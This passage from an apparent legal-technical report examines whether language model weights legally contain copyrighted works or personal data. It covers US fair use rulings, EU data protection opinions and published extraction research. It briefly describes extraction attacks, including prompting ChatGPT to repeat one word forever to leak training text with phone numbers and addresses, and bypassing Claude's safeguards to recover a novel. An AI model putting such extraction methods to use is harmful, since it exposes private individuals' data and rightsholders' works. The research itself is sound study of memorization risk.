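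A trained model differs from a video recorder, to which it is often compared, because a recorder copies every programme equally well. A model that has memorized *Harry Potter* is far better at producing *Harry Potter* than at producing a novel it never saw, and only the weights can explain the difference. The comparison matters because, in US law, someone who merely owns a machine that other people use to make illegal copies is not directly liable for those copies. Haviv and colleagues rely on this principle when they stress the user's role.

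Lemley and Cooper expect courts to be less strict, taking a functional approach and finding a copy in a model only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, is an author of both papers, which differ because one applies the words of the statute and the other predicts what judges will do with them. Mark Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

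No US court has ruled on the question yet. If one adopted the functional test, the extraction experiments suggest how it would apply:

- *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly be a copy. The model wrote out the book from its first few words, with help only at the chapter headings.
- *Harry Potter* in Gemini 2.5 Pro probably would be too, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered three-quarters of it for less than three dollars and without bypassing any safeguards.
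- *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B is doubtful. The model could complete nearly 80% of it, but only for someone who typed in 800 correct tokens before each continuation, and that person already has the book.
- *Sandman Slim* in the same model would not be a copy, because hardly any of it comes out.

The same file of weights would therefore be a copy of some books and not of others. This is legally ordinary, since a hard drive can also hold one novel and lack another. So a claimant has to prove, for each work, that the weights are a copy of it.

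The functional test has two problems. Extraction methods improve, so a model could become a copy years after its release because a researcher thought of a better prompt, even though its weights hadn't changed. Courts would also have to decide whether to count the software around the model. If they do, the same weights might be a copy when a developer publishes them for download but not when the developer runs them behind a filter. Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader rule avoids both problems, but it also covers text that nobody will ever see, like the passage at 10⁻²⁷ in the table.

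Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a work from a model doesn't show that the model is a copy of it. A PDF counts as a copy, they say, because ordinary software reliably turns it back into the work. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has holds the same information but arguably isn't a copy. In their view, extraction methods are unlike a PDF reader because they are noisy and depend on what the attacker already knows and wants. Cooper and colleagues, for example, extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with passages of the book. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to research that uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person has seen. Software that has already learned what pictures look like fills in whatever the scan lacks, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

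These comparisons fit some experiments. The passage at 10⁻²⁷ is like an encrypted file without a key. Books that chatbots recite only after further training, as in Liu and colleagues' study, are like the deleted file in another of the comparisons, which an expert can still recover from a hard drive. Getty's prompts, modelled on real captions, supplied much of the output.

These comparisons fit badly when the prompt contains almost nothing. A request for the chorus of "Atemlos" gives the song's title but none of its other lines. If the chorus has 100 tokens, it holds roughly 400 bits of information, and the title supplies very few of them, so the rest must come from the model. Even in the *Gatsby* experiment, the prompt identified the page but not how it continued. The comparison with brain scans fails for a similar reason, because a brain scan needs a separate program to fill the gaps, whereas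 a model only needs to run in the ordinary way. A memorized hit song is more like an encrypted file whose password is the song's title.

Other objections do not depend on the technology. Haviv and colleagues cite the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who argues that a focus on physical copying misses that copyright protects expression. Others say that a purely technical reproduction communicates nothing and so does not use the work "as a work". On this view, it would not matter if the weights held every lyric perfectly, as long as nobody could hear or read them. The argument is attractive for text that stays in the weights, but it is much less help to a developer whose chatbot recites the lyric on request. In the EU, it would also need a change in the law, or at least a generous reading of it, because the reproduction right expressly includes indirect and temporary copies. Discussing the Munich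 judgment, Okoń asks whether EU law should count a probabilistic encoding as a reproduction if nobody can perceive it directly.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, objects that the Munich ruling confuses auxiliary material with the work itself, because language models store statistical relationships and not verbatim text. It compares the ruling's approach to the EU's controversial protection for the preparatory design material of computer programs. The comparison is strained because design notes come before a program that a programmer still has to write, while the weights come after the lyric and the model can output the lyric from them. The post is right about how models store text, but that doesn't decide the case, because statistical relationships can encode a whole lyric.

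### Distribution, imports and destruction

The answer has large practical consequences because people copy models all the time. A developer that runs a chatbot installs the weights on many machines, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. If the weights contain a novel, each of these acts reproduces the novel. Lemley and Cooper give the example of a company that downloads one of Meta's Llama 3 models to its own server. The company would be a direct infringer even if its staff used the model only to sort invoices. In the United States it could still argue fair use, and that might well succeed for invoices. If the weights contain no copy, only particular outputs can infringe, and a company whose model never produces such outputs is not liable.

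A developer that offers weights for download also risks liability for distributing the works inside them. That risk is hard to manage because the developer can't take back downloaded files, and nobody has a full list of what any large model has memorized.

Imports matter because copyright is territorial. Getty dropped its main claim partly because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and Szpunar considered whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the EU. A developer could therefore train in whichever country has the most permissive rules and sell the result everywhere. But if the model is a copy, the developer makes a new copy whenever it installs the weights on a server in London or Frankfurt, so this strategy fails. This may be the most valuable part of the Munich ruling for European rightsholders, because it lets them sue at home over a model trained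 in the United States.

Even under the UK route, an importer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy. A small firm that downloads a popular model could plausibly say it had no idea. Published extraction results weaken that excuse for the works they cover.

Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. In the US, a judge can do this at the end of a case, and the order can include "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced, such as moulds and master tapes. A US plaintiff could argue that those words cover a model even if the court had decided that the weights were not a copy. Destruction is optional, though, and the judge would have to weigh a few memorized books against a product that millions of people use for other things. German law also allows destruction, unless it would be disproportionate.

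GEMA won an order that OpenAI stop reproducing nine lyrics in its model and outputs. This may be almost as demanding as an order to destroy the model, which GEMA did not get. OpenAI could comply with the part about outputs by blocking the lyrics, but that would leave the weights unchanged. To comply with the part about the model, it would have to remove the lyrics from the trained model, replace it with one that never learned them, or buy a licence. GEMA has made clear it wants OpenAI to buy a licence. According to Meese, GEMA seeks fees for training, for reproducing lyrics in outputs, and for what users then do with those outputs, such as publishing them.

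## Does US fair use depend on whether a model memorizes?

A US court could decide that a model's weights contain a copy of a song and still find the developer not liable, if making that copy was fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the law as unsettled in November 2026. Memorization has mattered less in the rulings so far than either side's arguments suggest. One judge found fair use while assuming that the model had memorized the books, and an appeals court rejected fair use for an AI system that never output the copied text.

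Memorization bears on three of the four fair use factors through what users can get the model to output. When courts consider the purpose of the use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim and does not simply replace the original. A chatbot that recites a novel on request is hard to defend as transformative. Developers copy whole works for training, so when courts consider the amount taken, they also look at how much reaches the public. Memorization also matters to market effect, because a recited novel can replace a sale. It does not affect the remaining factor, the nature of the work (creative or factual).

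The closest precedent is a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York on Google Books, a search engine for scanned library books that showed users only snippets. The plaintiffs tried to reconstruct books from the snippets, but even with a great deal of labour they recovered no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. The court concluded that this could not replace the book. In effect, it applied an extraction test, which a model would pass if too little of a book could be extracted to replace it. Llama 3.1 70B would easily pass for *Sandman Slim*, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail for *Harry Potter*.

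### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: fair use with memorization assumed

Three authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, even assuming, as they claimed, that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) quotes his comparison of the models to an aspiring writer who studies books to "turn a hard corner and create something different". Alsup also wrote that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies served the same transformative purpose.

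The authors had not alleged that Claude gave any user an infringing copy. Anthropic ran filtering software between its models and the public, and Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. His ruling therefore excuses memorized text as a by-product of building a model that writes new text, but not reciting the books to customers. Ahmed and colleagues later got nearly all of *Harry Potter* out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by bypassing its safeguards, so a court would first have to decide whether outputs obtained that way affect fair use.

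Anthropic lost on a separate point. It had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use, but building a general library from pirated copies was not. This claim doesn't depend on memorization, because a company that downloaded the same files and never trained a model would have faced it too.

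The pirated library was also the expensive part of the case. Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in it, about 480,000 works. US law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so Anthropic faced between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers past copying but not claims about Claude's outputs.

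### *Kadrey v. Meta*: fifty words

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case thirteen authors brought over Llama. They argued that Llama could reproduce text from their books. Chhabria rejected this argument because even prompts designed to draw out training data produced no more than 50 words from any of the books, which he thought too little to matter.

The finding fits the later result for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but it covers only the plaintiffs' books. J.K. Rowling could have brought the same claim with a near-exact copy of a whole novel as evidence. Developers who cite *Kadrey* for the idea that language models don't regurgitate are overgeneralizing.

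Because memorization varies so much from book to book, it is also a poor basis for a class action. Each owner would need a separate test, and most would find very little memorization. Pirated downloads affect every owner in a class in the same way, which helps explain why the piracy claim produced the large settlement. The court in the OpenAI litigation has not yet certified the proposed class of book authors (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

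The *Kadrey* plaintiffs also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected that too, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee, so the argument would defeat every fair use defence. The dispute over licence fees continues without reference to what models memorize. Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group for rightsholders, argues that healthy licensing markets for training now exist. Sag (2026) replies in an amicus brief that companies often buy licences to get access or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

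### Market dilution

Chhabria thought that Meta might well have lost if the authors had made a different argument, now known as market dilution. Under this theory, a model trained on their books could let its users produce huge numbers of competing books with very little time or effort, which could cut the authors' sales and discourage new writers. He expected the theory to win many cases for copyright owners, but these authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it.

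The market dilution theory of harm doesn't require memorization. Suppose two developers train models on the same 10,000 romance novels. One model has memorized 100 of them but otherwise writes badly, while the other has memorized none but can write a passable new romance in a minute. The first can replace the 100 books it memorized, and the owners of the other 9,900 have little reason to complain. The second replaces no particular book but may compete with all 10,000, so the model that generalizes better does more harm under this theory.

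Developers who prove that their model learns general patterns strengthen their fair use argument on the purpose of the use but weaken it on market dilution. Remedies for memorization don't solve the dilution problem. The goldfish loss, a training method that reduces memorization, left benchmark scores almost unchanged, so a model trained with it would presumably write competing romance novels about as well as an ordinary one.

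The harm is difficult to prove, though. Google told the UK government that no single text is necessary to its models, and if that is right, leaving one novel out of the training data would hardly change the competition its author faces. Courts can instead ask what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, as the Supreme Court did in a 1994 case about a parody song. This lets them consider all the novels together. But a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also write romances that sell, and the copying causes only the harm beyond what that model would cause.

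Alsup had already rejected the dilution theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Law360's *IP Notebook* still called the theory unsettled in September 2026. It is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups filed 56 briefs there, and by Kang's account at least 44 of them discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue and visibility. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said copyright gives Julia Quinn no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers choose them over her *Bridgerton* books.

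The foundation is right that no novelist can stop a rival's original book. But under the dilution theory, courts would count the lost sales when deciding whether copying *Bridgerton* for training was fair, without banning the new romances. A human rival normally makes no such copy, and the main legal question in the dispute is whether that distinction is enough. Sag thinks it isn't. He considers dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with individual rights, though he allows that a looser kind of substitution could count in some cases.

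### The Copyright Office report

The US Copyright Office had endorsed dilution several weeks before Chhabria did, in a "pre-publication" report on AI training released on 9 May 2025. The Office acknowledged that the question was new, but it read the law as covering any effect on the market, including competition from works that don't copy any particular work.

In the Office's view, copying a model's weights can count as reproducing a work, depending on whether the model has retained or memorized a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. Lemley and Cooper later expected courts to take a similar position. If a model has retained that much, someone who copies its weights afterwards may need their own fair use defence, even if they had no part in the training.

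The Office thought that copying whole works should count less against a developer whose guardrails effectively stop the model from outputting protected text. Overall, it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes.

The report does not bind any court. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she sued to keep the job. The federal government has since argued in the OpenAI litigation that training generative tools on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Judges can still adopt the Office's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but rightsholders can no longer present it as the view of the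 whole government.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: the copied text never came out

The first appellate ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions.

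Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question, often worded much like a headnote, followed by four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The system learned from these memos which passages answer which questions. Its users saw only passages from the opinions, which are not copyrighted.

Ross lost anyway, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each factor. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to anyone. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which helped Ross a little. Ross had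 taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the judges treated each one as a complete work. They added that Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had, and that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The market factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judge noted that Ross's AI was not generative because it created no new expression and only returned existing passages. Ross therefore could not argue, as chatbot developers do, that training is transformative because the model writes something new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that the headnotes were less creative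 than most of the works in the other lawsuits, and that Ross competed more directly with its source. Thomson Reuters had urged the court not to rule on every AI scenario.

| Case | Did the AI output the plaintiffs' text? | Was the training fair use? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | The authors alleged no infringing output, but the judge assumed memorization | Yes |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | No more than 50 words of any book | Yes, on the evidence these authors offered |
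| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Never | No |

Rightsholders still hope to use the ruling against chatbots. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes that case for the Copyright Alliance, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect tests of the ruling's reach almost immediately. The court's focus on the purpose of the finished product is the part most likely to apply to chatbots. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news serves some of the same purpose as a newspaper, even if it never repeats a sentence from one. The point about necessity applies less well, because no stock of free text covers modern life as ten million court opinions cover the law. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands,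 while the main chatbot cases are in New York and California.

### Were the *New York Times* prompts unfair?

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 received the opening of an article and continued it almost word for word. In another example, a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking an article and asked for the first paragraph, and ChatGPT supplied it. OpenAI answered that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It said the newspaper needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that contained parts of the articles and broke OpenAI's terms of use.

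Even if OpenAI's objection is accurate, it doesn't show that the model hadn't memorized the articles. Tens of thousands of attempts would not produce a long passage by luck, and the opening of an article doesn't supply the words that follow it. The objection is much better as an argument about market harm. If an article appears once in 10,000 attempts, nobody will cancel a subscription because of it. Sag similarly argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions".

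The difficulty is then deciding what counts as realistic. A reader who meets a paywall often has the first paragraph or two, and pasting them into a chatbot is not an exotic attack. Records of what people actually typed would be better evidence than either side's experiments, and in discovery the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Even a sample that large could miss rare copying. If it contained no recited articles, the true rate would very probably be below about 1 in 7 million conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to around 15 copies daily.

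An output can also infringe without repeating the original word for word. In October 2025, Judge Stein let novelists pursue a claim over a detailed ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a jury could find the summary too similar to the book. The issue there is how much of the story's expression the summary takes, which a memorization test based on matching tokens would miss.

Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in early November that publishers asserting 10.8 million works were still waiting for that ruling. If they won on every work, even minimum damages of $750 each would come to about $8 billion. One of the briefs, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. The foundation thinks training the models was probably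 fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. This second kind of copying doesn't depend on what the weights contain, as in Like Company's case against Google.

### Song lyrics

The music publishers' suit against Anthropic may produce the first US summary judgment that depends on a model's recitation of text. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Lyrics suit such a claim because many websites repeat them, which makes models more likely to memorize them.

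PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes the reply. Anthropic says that the lyrics were collected along with other web text, and that training on them was fair use under *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, and that it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics. On dilution, Anthropic quotes Universal Music Group telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement is awkward for Universal, one of the plaintiffs, but it describes the market at one moment, and the law also considers potential harm.

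Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). At that hearing, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

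The categories matter because the harm differs in each. If Claude prints a whole lyric on request, the answer can replace a visit to a licensed lyrics site, and memorization is central to the case. A mash-up combines recognizable lines from several songs, so a court has to decide how much protected expression remains. A new song in a familiar style copies no lyric, so it could count against Anthropic only through market dilution. A single ruling on "Claude's outputs" would have to cover all three. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a judge dismissed, with permission to amend, a second suit by the same publishers and others over more than 20,000 songs.

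### Does a model learn like a person?

Alsup's comparison with an aspiring writer is the best-known version of an argument that developers also make to governments. The argument is partly right, since models do learn general rules, as the division experiment showed. But Llama 3.1 70B also reproduced a whole novel, which hardly any reader could do. The Copyright Office objected that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies. That is true, but the model retains most books much less accurately than a reader does.

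Alsup used the comparison to describe the purpose of the training. His ruling doesn't depend on whether the comparison is accurate about storage, since he assumed that the models had memorized the books. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about purpose, and no extraction experiment can refute that claim.

The analogy with human learning also gives developers less protection than they tend to assume, because people can be liable for what they reproduce, even unintentionally. In 1976 a US court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". The analogy would therefore not help a developer whose model output a chorus it had memorized by accident.

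The analogy with human learning also can't settle whether the developer got the books lawfully. A student may learn from a library book but can't photocopy the whole library on the ground that the purpose is education. Chhabria objected to the analogy because he thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. His objection concerns the number of competing works and their effect on sales of the books used for training, so it doesn't depend on how closely the model's learning resembles a child's.

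## Does a model contain personal data?

Copyright protects an author's wording, while data protection law protects information about people, however short or public. A chatbot that has memorized one sentence of a novel is unlikely to cause its developer legal trouble, but one that has memorized a stranger's phone number might. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any handling of personal data, including storage. If a model's weights contain personal data, every company that keeps a copy of the model needs a legal basis, and the people concerned have rights over that data. If the weights contain none, the law still covers the training and the chatbot's conversations, but not the model file.

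### What four regulators think

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that a language model stores no personal data. Its main argument is that software splits text into fragments, called tokens, that are not information about anyone. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person, and the Commissioner thinks tokens and their relationships do not. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model itself, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

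The token argument would also imply that a phone book contains no personal data, because its individual letters aren't information about anyone. The information is in their order. "Müller" is a common name, so its spelling is a general pattern of German, but a model that gives a high probability to one particular address after one particular woman's name has learned something about her. The Munich court found the lyrics of "Atemlos" in OpenAI's models, although software had split them into tokens too. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorization can make the model itself personal data, and that publishing information doesn't remove its protection.

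The Commissioner's second argument is better. The EU court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise, researchers need the training data to confirm what they have found, and getting around a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. This is a reasonable description of an attack on a commercial chatbot, but it fits open-weight models less well because they have no safeguards to get around. Also, a person who gets a phone number from a chatbot doesn't need the training data to check it, since they can call the number.

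Denmark's regulator also thinks models contain no personal data. It compares a model to a statistical report, which is a good comparison for everything the model has not memorized. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* rejects both Hamburg's conclusion and the opposite one, that data protection law always covers a language model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took up the question five months after Hamburg because its members disagreed. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) starts from the premise that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Regulators must therefore assess each model separately, and a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting the personal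 data of people in the training data out of it is insignificant.

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned this into a procedure for developers. CNIL (2025) takes the EDPB's opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorize. The CNIL's more detailed *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model has probably stored personal data. These include names or faces in the training data, rare or repeated records, many weights relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. In one example, an organization has trained a language model on unaltered web text, and the CNIL concludes from the signs alone that the organization must attack its own model to see what data can be extracted.

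California's statute went furthest. A 2024 amendment to the state's privacy act, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. Lawmakers thus made the test whether a system can output the information, regardless of how its weights store it.

| Regulator | Technical premise | Does the model hold personal data? | Position in 2026 |
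|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Training leaves only fragments and general relationships | No | A discussion paper, at odds with the EDPB |
| EDPB | Weights can retain information about individuals | Depends on the model | The common reference for EU regulators |
| CNIL | Some models store part of their training data, and known signs help to predict which | Depends on analysis and usually on attack tests | Guidance dated January 2026, with more promised on the consequences |
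| California | A system that can output the information holds it in an abstract format | Yes, if the system can output it | In force |

### The EU's proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* explains that the definition would depend on who holds the information, so a record would be personal data for a company only if that company had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The Commission relied on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court. *EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the new wording only restates existing case law. The EU's data protection authorities disagree. Their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS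 (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in their October 2026 position, the member states rejected the proposed change and kept the existing definition of personal data, while adding standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes). According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, they also want to let companies train AI on personal data under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground, subject to people's right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states, so the current definition will apply for some time.

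The Commission's version would have made little difference to a model that outputs a name with an address, because the name identifies the person to anyone. It would have mattered more for a model that a hospital trained on coded patient records. A company that received the model without the list of codes could have argued that the records were not personal data for that company.

### What the EDPB's test requires

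A model fails the EDPB's test for anonymity if it was fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice or built to answer questions about people in its training data.

For any other model that learned from personal data, the developer must show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the weights is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for "any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. The developer has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. Relevant factors are the cost and time involved, what else the attacker may know, and how technology is developing.

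An output filter can reduce the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data by querying the model, but not the likelihood of someone extracting it directly from the weights, which the test also covers. A regulator may demand more tests for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

Developers who claim that a model is anonymous have to prove it with documents and tests. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at which sources the developer chose, what personal data it removed, and whether its training method limits memorization. Regulators should also look at tests against known attacks, including regurgitation, membership inference and reconstruction. Passing shows only that the model resists those particular attacks. If the documents don't convince a regulator, it can find that the developer breached the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting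 any data from the model.

The words "any data subject" make the test much harder than an ordinary measurement of memorization. Suppose a developer picks 10,000 people at random from its training data, tries to extract their details and fails every time. The share of people whose details it could extract is then very probably below 3 in 10,000. But if the training data mentions 100 million people, that could still be almost 30,000 people. To satisfy the EDPB, a developer has to search for the people whose details are most likely to be extractable.

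### Extracting names and phone numbers

Researchers have extracted personal information from a language model. Of the 604 pieces of training text that Carlini's team recovered from GPT-2 in 2021, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories, and another 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Some of the extracted strings appeared on only one web page, though often more than once.

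In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr prompted ChatGPT to repeat one word forever and extracted over 10,000 distinct passages of training text, spending about $200 on queries. They searched 15,000 of the outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays and similar details, and compared what they found with nine terabytes of web text. Memorized personal details appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain such details, they were real in 85.8% of cases.

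The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner objected that this study's $200 figure covers only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about the cost of the original research, but a less convincing one about the cost of repeating it before OpenAI responded, since anyone who had read about the prompt could have typed it.

Both studies count what models output, so they don't show how exposed a particular person is. Controlling the training data helps answer that question. In the Hubble project (2025), researchers trained models with up to 8 billion weights on as many as 500 billion tokens, and inserted invented biographies into that text a fixed number of times. How easily a detail could be recovered depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the training data. A password that appeared once in a smaller collection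 was easier to recover than the same password in a larger one. The 2026 study mentioned earlier recovered personal details almost only from prompts with strong clues, which also suggests that the risk is small for someone mentioned on the web once or twice.

Fine-tuning is riskier because the dataset is much smaller and often private. In a 2023 study, Nils Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, health care text and emails, and extracted up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks had. Sentence-level differential privacy greatly reduced the leakage, but they could still extract about 3% of the details.

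The CNIL gives an example of how a developer should treat this difference. A hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on coded medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, which requires strict safeguards. Or it can try harder attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected.

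### Why membership inference is weak on average

Membership tests can reveal something about a person when everyone in the training data has something in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data has learned his diagnosis. However, the Commissioner in Hamburg dismisses these tests as evidence because they don't recover any stored text.

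The strongest tests train many extra models, called reference models, some with the record and some without it. The tester notes how well each group predicts the record and then compares the model under attack with the two groups:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observed score if the record was in training) ÷ (probability of that score if it was not)

A ratio well above 1 points to membership. This is the same comparison that Zhang and colleagues used to define counterfactual memorization.

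For years this took too much computing to do for language models, so researchers used less demanding tests. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran the more demanding version, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, using over 20 billion tokens for the reference models. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. AUC is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, many verdicts on individual records were often no more consistent than coin tosses.

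Membership tests do poorly on average because one record among billions barely changes the weights, and because most records, like the formulaic stock option notices, resemble others that the model has seen. Unusual records don't resemble others in this way, so leaving one out makes a visible difference. The CNIL describes a network that recognizes household appliances from electricity use. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those households than about owners outside the training data. An attacker can use this difference to work out which households were in the data.

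As a rough calculation, assume that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.7 means that the two curves are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. If the tester accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the test catches about 1% of members. For unusual records, the curves might be 4 standard deviations apart, and the same test would catch about 82% of the members among them. If unusual records were rare, the average over both kinds would still look reassuring.

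Earlier, repetition seemed to be the main cause of memorization, and now rarity does, partly because the tests measure different things. A large language model mostly needs repetition to output a long passage verbatim, since it has to get every token right. A membership test needs only a small improvement in the model's predictions, and training on a rare record can produce that even if the model can't reproduce the record. The CNIL lists both rare and repeated records among those that models memorize first.

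### Which measurements could satisfy the EDPB?

The extraction rates that developers publish are averages over ordinary text, so they cannot show whether a model has memorized a particular person's details. A developer has both the weights and the training data, so it could search the data for every phone number or home address and calculate the probability that the model assigns to each one after its real context. It could then compare that probability with the one for a similar, invented detail. This would give a figure for each detail instead of an average, and would identify the people most at risk. The test would still cover only the contexts the developer tried.

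Reference models give a more precise result, including for rare records, but training them for the largest chatbots would be too expensive. They suit a small model, such as one a hospital trains on its own data.

Differential privacy is the only option that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. But its guarantee weakens quickly when a phone number appears on several pages, and training with it makes the model worse at most tasks.

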